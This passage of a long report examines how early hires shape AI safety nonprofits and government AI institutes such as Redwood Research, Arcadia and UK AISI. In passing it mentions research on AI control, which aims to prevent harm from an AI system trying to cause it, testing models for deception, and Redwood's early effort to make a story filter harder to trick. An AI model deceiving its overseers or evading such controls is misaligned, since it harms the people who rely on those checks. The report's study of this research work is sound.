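A candidate can use the same rule. For them, V is what they would gain from a job that suits them, C is the cost of leaving a job that doesn't, and W is the value of their present job or of the offers they would turn down. They usually know less than the founder about the organization's money and internal disagreements, so they should ask about both:

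- **How many months of pay does the organization already have?** A grant that the founder expects to win is different from money in the bank.
- **What should I have finished after six months?** A vague answer may mean that the founder doesn't yet know what kind of person the team needs. That can suit someone who wants to define the job, but not someone who wants clear direction.
- **Who has left, and may I speak to them?** In a team of four, even one departure can reveal a lot.
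- **How did you choose the people who are here, and who will choose the next ones?** The answer shows whether there is a written hiring bar and how much influence an early employee would have on it.
- **What happens if I disagree with you about a result?** The candidate should ask for a recent example, because most founders will say that they welcome disagreement.
- **What will this job be when there are twenty staff?** The founder may plan to hire a manager above the candidate, or may expect the candidate to become one.

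A paid trial also lets candidates see how the team behaves when something goes wrong, which is hard to learn from an interview.

A candidate should usually decline if the founder won't say how long the money will last, or if several former employees independently describe the same mistreatment. They should be equally wary if a current employee has a record of dishonesty and the founder plans to do nothing about it. The merger study suggests that most people who join a dishonest colleague would stay honest, but even an honest researcher could end up with their name on that colleague's false result. Joining in the hope of reforming such a person is a poor plan, particularly for someone who can't dismiss them.

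Other problems depend on the candidate's circumstances. Six months of funding may be acceptable to someone with savings who could easily find another job, but not to someone whose visa depends on their employer. A candidate who doubts their ability should say which part of the work worries them and suggest a trial task, because the founder may need that skill less than the candidate thinks. Someone who prefers settled procedures can turn down the job now and ask the founder to get in touch when the organization has twenty people.

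## First hires at AI safety nonprofits

Most evidence about first hires at AI safety nonprofits comes from people who run these organizations, recruit for them or want to join them. They know the work firsthand, but many would benefit if readers accepted their conclusions. For example, a founder who wants funders to support more new groups has a reason to say that good applicants are going to waste.

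Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that there should be more AI safety organizations. He had recently started one himself, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and he admitted that this biased him. Apollo was hiring at the time, and Hobbhahn thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organizations. He also knew of people whom larger employers and training programmes had rejected but who, in his view, clearly deserved a job in the field. He thought the main problem was that existing groups were growing too slowly to hire them.

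Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as jobs. The lower figure counts people who could do useful work within a month, and the higher one includes people who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no formal method and relied on impressions from his own hiring and from conversations with other employers. He concluded that funders should back more new groups even if over half of them failed, because many of the people those groups employed would otherwise not work on AI safety.

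### What employers have said since

Several groups have since interviewed employers about whom they need, including MATS Research, which trains people for research jobs in AI safety, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. A group of experienced professionals trying to enter the field also published two rounds of interviews in 2026. They focused mainly on "generalists", the field's word for people who do operations, management and other work besides research.

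| Interviewers | Sample | Interviewers' own interest |
|---|---|---|
| MATS Research, late 2025 | 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders | Its trainees apply for these jobs |
| BlueDot Impact, undated | More than 10 hiring managers | It recommends its own course to applicants |
| Career-changers, first round | 7 interviews and 1 written reply from senior staff, mostly at training and governance groups | They were looking for a way into the field |
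| Career-changers, second round | 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, and 7 employers or recruiters | As above |

None of these samples is random, and they may overlap because the field has few employers. In their first round, the career-changers approached about 20 organizations but had only seven conversations, two of them with the same person. Most of the job-seekers in the second round came forward after reading about the first, so people who had found the process frustrating may have been more likely to take part.

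Employers still describe a surplus of junior applicants, but they are now more concerned about a shortage of senior researchers. MATS Research found that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organizations therefore look for people who need little supervision, even when they can afford to hire more people. Groups with fewer than 50 staff also told BlueDot Impact that they wanted people who could lead work independently and cared about the risks from AI.

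This weakens the case for the upper end of Hobbhahn's range, because someone who needs six months of mentoring is a suitable hire only if a mentor is available. Hobbhahn had anticipated this objection and replied that many fairly junior people could learn to mentor if more organizations gave them the chance. The later interviews don't test whether that is true.

The number of applicants is a poor guide to how many could do the job. One organization received 670 applications for one job running special projects. Another employer said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked ready to advance, but recruiters described applicants who could not discuss the experience on their CVs. In one organization's work trial, people with impressive operations records did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

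Employers told MATS Research that they "cannot afford hiring mistakes" while supervisors are so scarce. Seven of the 18 job-seekers thought this caution went too far, although rejected candidates may be biased by their rejection. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. In the previous section's example, waiting was worthwhile for at most seven and a half months, so an eight-month hiring process could cancel the benefit of being selective.

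### Researchers or operations staff first

Researchers start many of these nonprofits and usually know other researchers, so they tend to hire researchers first. In 2026 a specialist who had spent 12 years setting up operations at young nonprofits in other sectors warned AI safety founders about four mistakes that such organizations make in their first year:

- They have no working board or clear rules about who decides what, until a dispute or a funder forces them to create some.
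- They put off legal and financial basics, such as data protection and checks on where money comes from.
- They have no regular way to coordinate work, so everything has to go through the founder.
- They fill the most visible gap first, when a researcher-founder would often gain more from someone who takes over operations.

The specialist admitted being new to AI safety and had no examples from the field. Someone who does this work for a living is also likely to think founders need it early. The warning about legal basics should still apply to AI safety charities, which have to pay staff and handle personal data like any other charity. The advice on hiring order is less certain, since it depends on how well the founder can manage without help.

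The career-changers' interviews give some examples from the field. At one organization, people with no operations background ran operations, and colleagues had to correct their work. Elsewhere, researchers became managers out of a sense of duty. One person joined a six-year-old organization with no record of how it had made past decisions, and had to reconstruct its history by asking one former employee after another. Choi and colleagues suspected this kind of loss in young firms but did not measure it.

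A founder can get help without hiring anyone. In *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things* (2026), the founder of Formation Research estimates that legal and administrative work took only about 5 percent of working time, thanks to BlueDot and Impact Ops, which provides operations support. The founder also asked a few trusted people to act as unofficial trustees, and some later joined the legal board. But Formation Research had not yet built a founding team, and an organization with ten employees could need much more help.

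Accounts also differ on how hard it is to recruit operations staff. Hobbhahn worried about this before starting Apollo, but found that many good people wanted the work. He thought earlier groups had struggled because they sometimes presented the job as everything nobody else wanted to do. That description could also cause trouble later by creating a position imprint, where colleagues expect every successor to pick up the same leftover tasks.

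By contrast, Topaz, agucova and Bates argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026) that the field badly lacks programme managers, operators and founders. They had an interest in this conclusion because they were announcing a residency to train such people. BlueDot Impact's event page, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, reports that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants while other vacancies often attract only a few. The page takes these figures from two other analyses, so they are not a separate count.

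Both accounts could be true of different organizations. In the career-changers' first round, the leader of a small, established research group said operations hiring was not a serious problem, because the group had recently filled the post through a referral. A founder with fewer contacts might find the same job very hard to fill.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had someone responsible for operations almost from the start. In *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, Shlegeris (2021) lists a chief operating officer who also worked as a software engineer, and says Redwood was hiring an office operations manager as well as researchers and engineers.

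A new alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, began with researchers. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Draganov hired seven researchers at once. He led the research and managed the programme himself, and the team then advertised for a programme manager and a communications and operations associate. The team could probably start with researchers because Arcadia already existed and a co-director, Robertson, had run other programmes there.

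A founder without such a host should probably arrange operations support before hiring several researchers. A part-time employee or an outside provider could supply it, as long as someone other than the research lead is responsible for it.

### Insiders or outsiders

Employers in the field rely heavily on personal connections when hiring. MATS Research found that the strongest evidence for a candidate was having worked with them directly, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment the employer trusted. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because professors describe all their students as brilliant. In the career-changers' first round, four contributors named personal connections as their most common way of hiring, and all but one of the rest implied the same.

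Early staff influence who is hired next. An AI safety nonprofit that hires mostly from one training programme could end up with a uniform workforce, as Danish firms did after repeatedly hiring early staff from the same sources.

The case for hiring insiders, which Ben made in the imaginary dialogue, is that staff need to understand the organization's strategy. A former leader of a small group in Australia and New Zealand made a milder version of this case in reply to the career-changers' findings. He thought an organization could hire an accountant who would only ever be an accountant, but that most other staff might later want promotion to jobs that require a grasp of strategy. Some interviewees had claimed that staff could acquire this in a few weeks, but he doubted they could do so without a great deal of individual mentoring.

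One employer gave a counterexample, a senior professional with no AI safety experience who was hired to manage relations with outside institutions. The employer said this person learned the necessary background within weeks and greatly improved the organization's efficiency, but this is a single case. The interviewees disagreed about how much research experience matters for research managers. One thought that a good project manager without research experience would struggle, and another thought that seniority mattered more because the manager could pick up the background quickly.

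Hiring only insiders can also leave a team without anyone who has managed people before. Several interviewees said the field lacked senior staff who knew how businesses and government institutions work. The interviewee with the most direct hiring experience preferred operations candidates who had worked at other nonprofits because they were used to grants and legal reporting.

BlueDot Impact describes a compromise in which employers accept people with strong records elsewhere if they have thought seriously about AI risk. But employers can easily confuse caring about the problem with belonging to the community. In the career-changers' second round, five people on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly tested whether candidates had attended certain events or knew the usual vocabulary. BlueDot also says employers see its course as a strong sign of motivation. That may be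 true, but the claim also helps BlueDot attract students.

Outsiders may also face assumptions about their previous work. Someone with more than 20 years in public health reported that several people had said former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. This person replied that public health staff often have to act quickly on new problems with little information.

Deliberately hiring people with different outlooks also has drawbacks. The Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on reasoning and helped run a summer programme that produced AI safety researchers, chose early staff partly for their different perspectives. One of its four founding members later said this made the organization fertile but also unusually difficult to work in. She accepted part of the blame, saying she had not known how to make it easier, and credited later staff with making the organization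 more stable.

A founder can decide for each post how much a new hire needs to know on the first day. The first research lead may need to understand the field's main disagreements, while an operations manager could learn them on the job. A work test is fairer to outsiders than a conversation about shared ideas, if it tests the actual job. One job-seeker's test covered different skills from those in the job description.

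### How fast to hire

A new group can search more widely without waiting longer for applications. In an internal memo later made public, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, advised its staff not to rely on job advertisements, because the best candidates may never see or answer them. It recommended that they:

- ask colleagues and training programmes for names;
- ask who is best at a specific skill, not who is generally excellent;
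- ask each person they contact to suggest others, even if that person doesn't want the job;
- keep a list of strong people for future posts.

The memo reports that asking for further names led to many useful calls, though its author had doubted it would work. It does not say whether the people SaferAI hired this way did better than those who answered advertisements. The method also takes a lot of time, since a strong candidate may need three or four conversations before applying. The memo cites Sam Altman's advice that founders spend a third to a half of their time on hiring.

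A hiring search that starts with current employees' contacts may never reach people outside their circle. A founder could reduce this risk by starting some referral chains with people in other sectors.

Arcadia had to hire quickly once it won funding to work with UK AISI's alignment team. Draganov and Robertson paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and graded the proposals without knowing who wrote them. Draganov thought this test and the applicants' references were the best guides to research ability, and that interviews mainly showed whether someone would fit in.

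That differs from general hiring research, which finds that structured interviews predict job performance somewhat better than work samples. The difference may be because writing a proposal is closer to a researcher's job than most work samples are, or because Arcadia's interviews were informal. The team was only about four months old, so Draganov could not yet know how well the test had predicted later performance.

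Assessing candidates faster may also make it harder to tell whether they can work independently, which is what employers most want to know. Some employers told MATS Research that a four-week trial would let them assess four to five times as many candidates as a longer fellowship. But others said that even three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

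Hiring seven people at once also meant that newcomers had almost no existing staff to copy. Robertson therefore planned the team's culture before they arrived, borrowing from LASR Labs. In a call for applicants, she describes LASR Labs as a programme in which teams of four spend 12 weeks writing a paper with an experienced supervisor. She and Draganov did not claim that the plan had worked, because the team had only just started.

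Robertson was due to leave at the end of June 2026 for Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Her departure could help show whether the team's culture depends on her. But if the team keeps habits that LASR Labs also has, those habits may come from Arcadia's existing programmes rather than from the team's first researchers.

### Redwood Research's account of its mistakes

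Redwood's leaders have described their early mistakes in unusual detail. In January 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who helped lead Redwood from the beginning, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined in its first year, published *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which runs nearly four hours. They explain how competition for recruits affected what Redwood published and how a founder's talents influenced its choice of research, but they do not name anyone they should not have hired.

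Redwood had about six people when it began its first AI safety project in 2021. They tried to build a filter that would reliably stop a language model from continuing stories with descriptions of injuries. Their methods made the filter somewhat harder to trick, but the first published account overstated the results. Critics objected, including Holden Karnofsky, whom Shlegeris had listed as a board member in 2021. Redwood then apologized and published a more cautious account.

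Shlegeris partly blames Redwood's exaggerated results on pressure to look strong. Redwood wanted to be the obvious place for AI safety researchers to work and was competing with Anthropic, then a new AI company, for recruits. He now thinks Redwood should have insisted on accuracy and attracted people who cared about it. This fits Schneider's idea that an organization's reputation influences who applies, but Shlegeris gives no evidence that the exaggerated results attracted the wrong people.

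In late 2021 Redwood also began to study how AI models work internally, a field called interpretability. Shlegeris says this was partly because he thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which turned out not to be the skill the work needed most. By December 2022 he had become much more pessimistic about interpretability. Greenblatt attributes many of the mistakes to poor judgment about which experiments to try first and when to give up.

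Hiring more researchers might not have fixed this. Redwood's later paper on AI control, the study of how to prevent harm even from an AI system that is trying to cause it, took two or three people about four months. Shlegeris and Greenblatt consider it much more successful than their early work, although Shlegeris thinks they were also lucky in their choice of experiment.

After that paper, they seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, and staff sometimes asked how secure their jobs were. A candidate who asked only how many months of funding Redwood had would have missed this risk, so it is also worth asking founders what might lead them to close the organization.

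Redwood's choice of interpretability fails the three-part test for a founder effect because it did not outlast Shlegeris's time there. Redwood turned to other research before he left. Shlegeris attributes the choice partly to himself, although Anthropic's unpublished work and advice from Paul Christiano, another board member, also influenced it.

A better candidate is Redwood's habit of asking what an AI company should do if it had to make a powerful system safe immediately. Shlegeris was already giving talks on this question in 2021. Redwood kept asking it through several changes of project, and a discussion of it in 2023 led to the work on AI control. The habit therefore meets the first condition, that it traces to early staff.

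The Redwood example does not yet meet the second condition, because Shlegeris and Greenblatt still worked there and were asking the question themselves when they recorded the podcast. Whether it meets the third is doubtful, since any nonprofit that wants to influence AI companies has a reason to ask what those companies could do now. The case for a founder effect would be stronger if researchers who had never worked with either man kept up the habit and similar nonprofits with different early staff had not adopted it.

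## Recruiting the first technical staff inside government

The founders of a nonprofit can offer a job to anyone they can afford. Officials who set up a technical AI unit need the same scarce researchers, but they must recruit, pay and dismiss people under rules already set elsewhere in government.

UK AISI began as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. When the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher who specialized in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join the department that April.

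### Rules the first staff could not change

In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government". But DSIT's most senior official was still responsible for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and the taskforce's appointees had to follow the department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy. The taskforce's main advantage was political priority. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the secretary of state, and Sunak released one of his senior officials, Ollie Ilott, to direct it.

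Pay was the most obvious difficulty. In its second report, published in October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, and that it could not compete with companies on pay. By May 2026, staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star. Many of them had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

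A lack of money does not seem to be the main reason for the pay ceiling. The AI Security Institute's undated *About* page lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Paying 100 people £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million before pensions and payroll taxes, or about 22 percent of that budget. Paying each of them another £100,000 would add £10 million, a large but possible increase. A more likely obstacle is that specialists elsewhere in government would ask for the same raise.

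Recruitment is also slower, because British civil-service posts normally require an open competition. In October 2023, the taskforce invited "expressions of interest" as well as advertising particular jobs. Three years later, four of the eight listings on the AI Security Institute's job board were still invitations to express interest. These help officials find candidates before a post opens, but they don't shorten the checks that follow. The institute's progress reports don't include how long hiring takes.

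GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that security clearance is lengthy and can prevent experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. This is awkward for an institute that recruits from around the world. Clearance could also affect which early staff have the most influence, since recruits from the intelligence agencies may be able to start classified work while their colleagues wait. GovInsider also reports that rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff.

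There is less evidence on dismissal. A British department that wants to dismiss someone for poor work normally has to warn them, give them time to improve and allow an appeal. Slower dismissal justified only a slightly longer search in the earlier example of a four-person nonprofit, so departments have a reason to choose carefully but not to leave a post empty for a year.

A government unit can also avoid the problem by borrowing people. The taskforce borrowed the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on secondment. It also gave work to outside groups. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, studied the overlap between AI and hacking, and Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn had recently founded, worked on the loss of human control over AI systems. The taskforce had 11 such partners by October 2023. If a partner does poor work, the unit can let the agreement end without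 dismissing anyone, but some of the expertise stays outside government.

### Hogarth's Anthropic shares

Conflict-of-interest rules can cost a recruit more than the pay ceiling does. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. He sold his stake after he joined so that he wouldn't profit from a company his staff were assessing.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, by the time of the New York Times article, could soon have been worth $900 billion, or 225 times as much. An early investor's stake would have grown by less, because issuing new shares reduces the fraction of the company that existing shareholders own. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that the decision was "expensive" but right.

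DSIT's policy already covered conflicts of interest, so his sale is not a founder effect, even if later recruits have followed his example. But the sale shows that such rules may discourage researchers who have spent several years at a successful AI company, because they may have much of their wealth in its shares, while a new graduate has none to sell. A unit that applies the rules strictly could therefore find it easier to recruit academics and younger people than the senior industry staff it most wants.

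The taskforce's appointees were also subject to the government's business appointment rules, which can delay or restrict the jobs officials take after they leave. Before accepting an offer, someone who plans to return to an AI company should ask about these rules, what shares they would have to sell, and what work they could do while waiting for clearance.

### How the technical team grew

The first recruits came from universities, AI companies and safety nonprofits. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director but kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. In October the taskforce announced two more senior recruits. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence,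 which tests AI systems for social harms.

The taskforce also appointed an advisory board before it had many staff. Its members included the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The board gave the taskforce early links to both AI researchers and the security services.

At first, the taskforce measured its progress in combined years of experience instead of headcount.

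| Date | Technical staff | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | not given | more than 50 |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 |
| Early 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | more than 30 | not given |
| Undated, between late 2025 and August 2026 | more than 100 | not given |

Total years of experience is a poor measure of a team. One person with eight years adds as much to the total as eight people with one year each, and the total doesn't measure how good they are or how many have left. If the 23 technical researchers accounted for all 168 years in early 2024, they averaged about seven years each.

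The AI Security Institute planned to have 50 to 60 technical staff by the end of 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, reported just over half that number. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's post for the institute's first anniversary that November, reported that it had evaluated 16 models but gave no staff numbers, so it is unclear whether the institute met its target.

More recent figures conflict. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which is hard to square with a technical staff of more than 100 plus policy and operations staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026) describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years. The newspaper may have counted only technical staff.

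Most of the current team joined after the first year. Even if everyone on the technical staff in May 2024 had stayed, they would make up only about a third of it now. Weber's growth experiment suggests that newcomers need to see how a group behaved before they arrived. If so, a unit that triples in size needs good records of its early decisions.

### Recruits who attract other recruits

Some early staff were useful partly because other researchers wanted to work with them. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might find some good people but would perhaps never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Seven months later Hogarth announced in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that Irving was joining as a research director. In the same report he invited applications from anyone who would love to work with Irving, Leung, Gal or Chris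 Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had also just joined.

Irving then helped with recruitment. In an October 2024 post on the AI Security Institute's blog, he explained why he had joined and why other technical people should. This is the attraction stage of the process Schneider described. Hogarth also thanked AI researchers outside the government who had urged their contacts to join.

Personal networks seem to have influenced the choice of partners too. The first team included people who had worked at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and the taskforce partnered with both. Christiano had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing group was another early partner. But few organizations tested advanced models in 2023, so different staff might have chosen the same partners.

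None of the progress reports shows how many people applied because of a particular colleague. The institute also offered researchers the chance to test models before release, use large public computing facilities and advise a government directly, which few other employers could. Some would probably have come for that work whoever their colleagues were.

### Tours of duty

Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", a limited period of public service before they return to a company or university. A short tour limits how much pay they give up. A researcher who could earn $1 million a year at an AI company would forgo about $1.6 million over two years at the institute's pay ceiling, and about $8 million over ten.

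Short stays make slow recruitment more damaging, because posts fall vacant more often. If each person stays for *s* years and the unit then takes *r* years to replace them, the share of posts that are empty at any time is

r ÷ (s + r)

Suppose a unit has 60 posts and takes six months to fill each vacancy. If people stay for two years, a fifth of the posts, or 12, will be empty on average. If they stay for four years, a ninth will be empty, or about 7. A unit that relies on tours should therefore start looking for a successor before each one ends. If it starts early enough, the person leaving can also train their replacement.

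Short tours of duty also make founder effects easier to detect. If most people leave within three years, nearly everyone in the fifth year will have joined after the first staff left, so any habit that survives must have passed from one group to the next. In a nonprofit whose founders stay for a decade, it can take much longer to learn whether their habits will outlast them.

The institute has published too little about departures to show how long people stay. Its progress reports name a few people who left but give no turnover rate. Krueger returned to academic work after about six months. Chowdhury gave up her role about three months after the taskforce announced it, partly to concentrate on other projects. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on the institute's strategy for two years, was due to leave for the Cooperative AI Foundation in October 2026. These cases can't be used to estimate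 turnover because they leave out researchers whose departures were not announced.

### Who runs the institute now

Ilott directed the institute until 2025. That August he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, a post that includes responsibility for the institute, according to his government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* suggested that the appointment confirmed the institute's focus on national security.

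UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. The web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 30 November, describes both men as directors.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had both been involved from the beginning. De Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser and led the work of setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He held that post until July 2024 and returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment (Trendall, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, 2026). Burnikell was head of safety in the original taskforce and later led the institute's technical research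 teams, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Ilott now leads a different AI Taskforce, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

Leung was chief technology officer by May 2024 and became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. At the end of September 2026 she stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course" but named no new chief technology officer. The institute's job board did not list that post in October.

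The institute has had three directors in three years, but people who joined in 2023 still hold several of the most important posts. CAISI has been less stable. Its director resigned in 2026 after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

Staff continuity at UK AISI makes founder effects harder to identify. An early habit may survive because the people who started it are still there to insist on it, as with founders' blueprints in Silicon Valley.

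### What came from early staff

The institute's access to unreleased models began with political commitments. Several large AI companies promised early access in June 2023, when DSIT had one frontier AI researcher. At the Bletchley summit, nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release.

Staff may deserve more credit for keeping that access. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems it reports. Companies have more reason to share a model with people who find real faults in it. They also have reasons to stay on good terms with the British government, so it is hard to tell how much the access depends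 on the staff's reputation and how much on ministers' support.

Ministers' support and funding explain most of the institute's size. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, £66 million is about $88 million, almost nine times what CAISI was due to receive in 2026. With CAISI's budget, the same early staff could not have built a team of 100. Political support has also continued under a Labour government. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, relied on the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell when he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

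The early staff have less power over the institute's legal position. Ilott and Leung reported in 2024 that the government planned to define the institute in law. Two years later, its website still described it as a research organization within DSIT, although UKTN had reported that the government had scrapped that department. Ministers can reorganize a unit like this more easily than one that Parliament has created.

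The idea of a "startup in government", which Hogarth used in 2023, has outlasted Ilott's time as director, and a version of it is still on the institute's About page. It has not clearly outlasted the people who introduced it, since Hogarth was still chair in May 2026 and de Zoete is a startup founder himself. The phrase is also not proof that the institute works quickly. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of members of Parliament, complained to de Zoete that it had waited almost two months for a reply to a meeting request. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away.

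At least one early practice seems to have disappeared. Hogarth had promised to judge the taskforce by its staff's combined years of experience, but the institute's May 2024 report gave a headcount instead. He was still in charge, so an organization can quickly drop even its chair's preferred measure once it has a simpler one.

The first researchers' influence is more likely to show in the choice of research topics. In February 2024 the institute said it would test whether AI could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, how AI systems act without supervision, how well their safeguards work, and how the systems affect society. It was still studying all of these in 2026, after a change of name and two changes of prime minister. The security services would probably have asked for work on weapons and cyberattacks, though, whoever the first researchers were.

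Research on how AI affects people is less obviously a job for a security institute. Chowdhury joined the taskforce partly to develop this research, and Summerfield took it over soon after she left. In 2025 the institute published a study finding that chatbots can change people's political opinions, and in October 2026 it was advertising for an engineer to lead work on "human influence". This could be a founder effect, but Summerfield was still one of the institute's research leaders when it last listed them, so the work may have continued because he stayed. The taskforce had also chosen "societal harm" as one of four subjects for its demonstrations at the Bletchley summit, so ministers may have wanted the work too.

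Irving may have had a similar influence on alignment research. He is best known for "debate", a proposed way of aligning AI systems that are more capable than people. When Irving joined, Hogarth announced that the institute would look beyond testing to more basic safety research. It now has an alignment team, which worked with Arcadia's new group. The timing is consistent with Irving's influence, but as chief scientist he could still direct the work himself. The case for a founder effect would be much stronger if his successors kept the team after he left, even if ministers would have been content with testing alone.

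### The European Commission's AI Office

The best way to separate the influence of early staff from other causes would be to compare UK AISI with a similar unit that had different staff and rules. The European Commission's AI Office is an obvious choice because it also needs people who can assess advanced models but hires them through standard EU recruitment. However, there is little evidence for such a comparison. Judging whether EU recruitment rules held the office back would require reliable figures on the size of its technical safety staff and how long it took to fill their posts and appoint a scientific adviser.

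The comparison would be imperfect even with those figures. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office legal powers over companies that sell advanced models in Europe, while UK AISI has no regulatory power and depends on their voluntary cooperation. The reputation of its first staff may therefore matter more to UK AISI, because companies have to deal with the AI Office regardless of who works there.

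## Early staff and outside reputation at the US institute

CAISI, like UK AISI, can't make companies hand over their models, so it also depends on whether outsiders think it is worth dealing with. When it opened as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it had no results yet, so outsiders could judge it only by its staff and where they had worked before. Its history is a useful test of how long a reputation based on staff lasts, because the institute has since been through a change of president, two changes of name and several changes of leadership.

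### How a new organization borrows a reputation

A young biotechnology company may have no drug to sell and few patents, so investors find it hard to value. Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999), in *Interorganizational endorsements and the performance of entrepreneurial ventures*, argued that investors then judge the company by its associates. They studied 301 young biotechnology firms backed by venture capital, recording how soon each firm went public and, for the 121 that did, its market value at the time. They also scored the prominence of each firm's business partners and corporate shareholders, using measures such as patents and links to other companies.

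Firms with prominent associates went public sooner and at higher valuations, and the benefit was much larger when outsiders knew little about the firm. Chicago Booth's *Building a Name*, an article about the study, compares two of the firms. Invitron went public before it was three years old, with the chemical company Monsanto as a shareholder. Cytogen went public at six years old, with a similarly respected shareholder, American Cyanamid. The researchers' model predicts that Monsanto's backing raised Invitron's value by 91 percent, while American Cyanamid's raised Cytogen's by less than 1 percent. Both figures are estimates, since nobody can know what the firms would have been worth without these shareholders.

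Some of the benefit may have causes other than reputation. A large company can inspect a laboratory before it invests, so it may choose better firms, and it can also help a small firm get a drug approved. Stuart and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit did come from status, but they could not assign partners to firms at random.

The comparison between Invitron and Cytogen suggests that a borrowed reputation usually fades as an organization builds its own record. It would therefore be unlikely to produce a founder effect unless the organization used it to obtain something that lasts. Firms do seem to do this, since those in the same sample with well-known shareholders were also more likely to have prominent partners and to hire prestigious investment banks.

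Stuart and colleagues studied ties between companies, but a new government office draws its reputation mainly from its staff. The closest evidence on people is Higgins and Gulati's *Getting Off to a Good Start* (2003), which traced the careers of more than 3,200 executives and directors of biotechnology firms over five years. Firms whose leaders had worked at prominent drug, healthcare or biotechnology companies were more likely to win the backing of a prestigious investment bank when they went public. Firms whose leaders came from a wider range of organizations also attracted more prestigious banks. However, every firm in the sample eventually went public, so the study can't show whether well-connected leaders save a firm from failing.

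### Different audiences for the same agency

The people who judge a government agency often want different things from it, whereas a biotechnology firm's bank and investors both want it to make money. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organization's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of several audiences. For an AI testing office, those audiences include the companies whose models it tests, the researchers it hopes to hire, the legislature and the president's staff.

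An early hire's past affiliation may reassure other researchers and alarm politicians, and the agency can't easily get one reaction without the other. Researchers may treat five years at an AI safety organization as evidence of the hire's skill, and so of the agency's capacity. A politician may treat the same five years as evidence of what the agency intends to do, such as slowing the industry down. If that impression is false, a new agency has no history it can point to in order to correct it.

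Carpenter and Krause offer a way of thinking about agencies, but they do not estimate how much any single appointment matters. Whether early staff affect an agency's outside reputation depends on the case.

### The first leadership team

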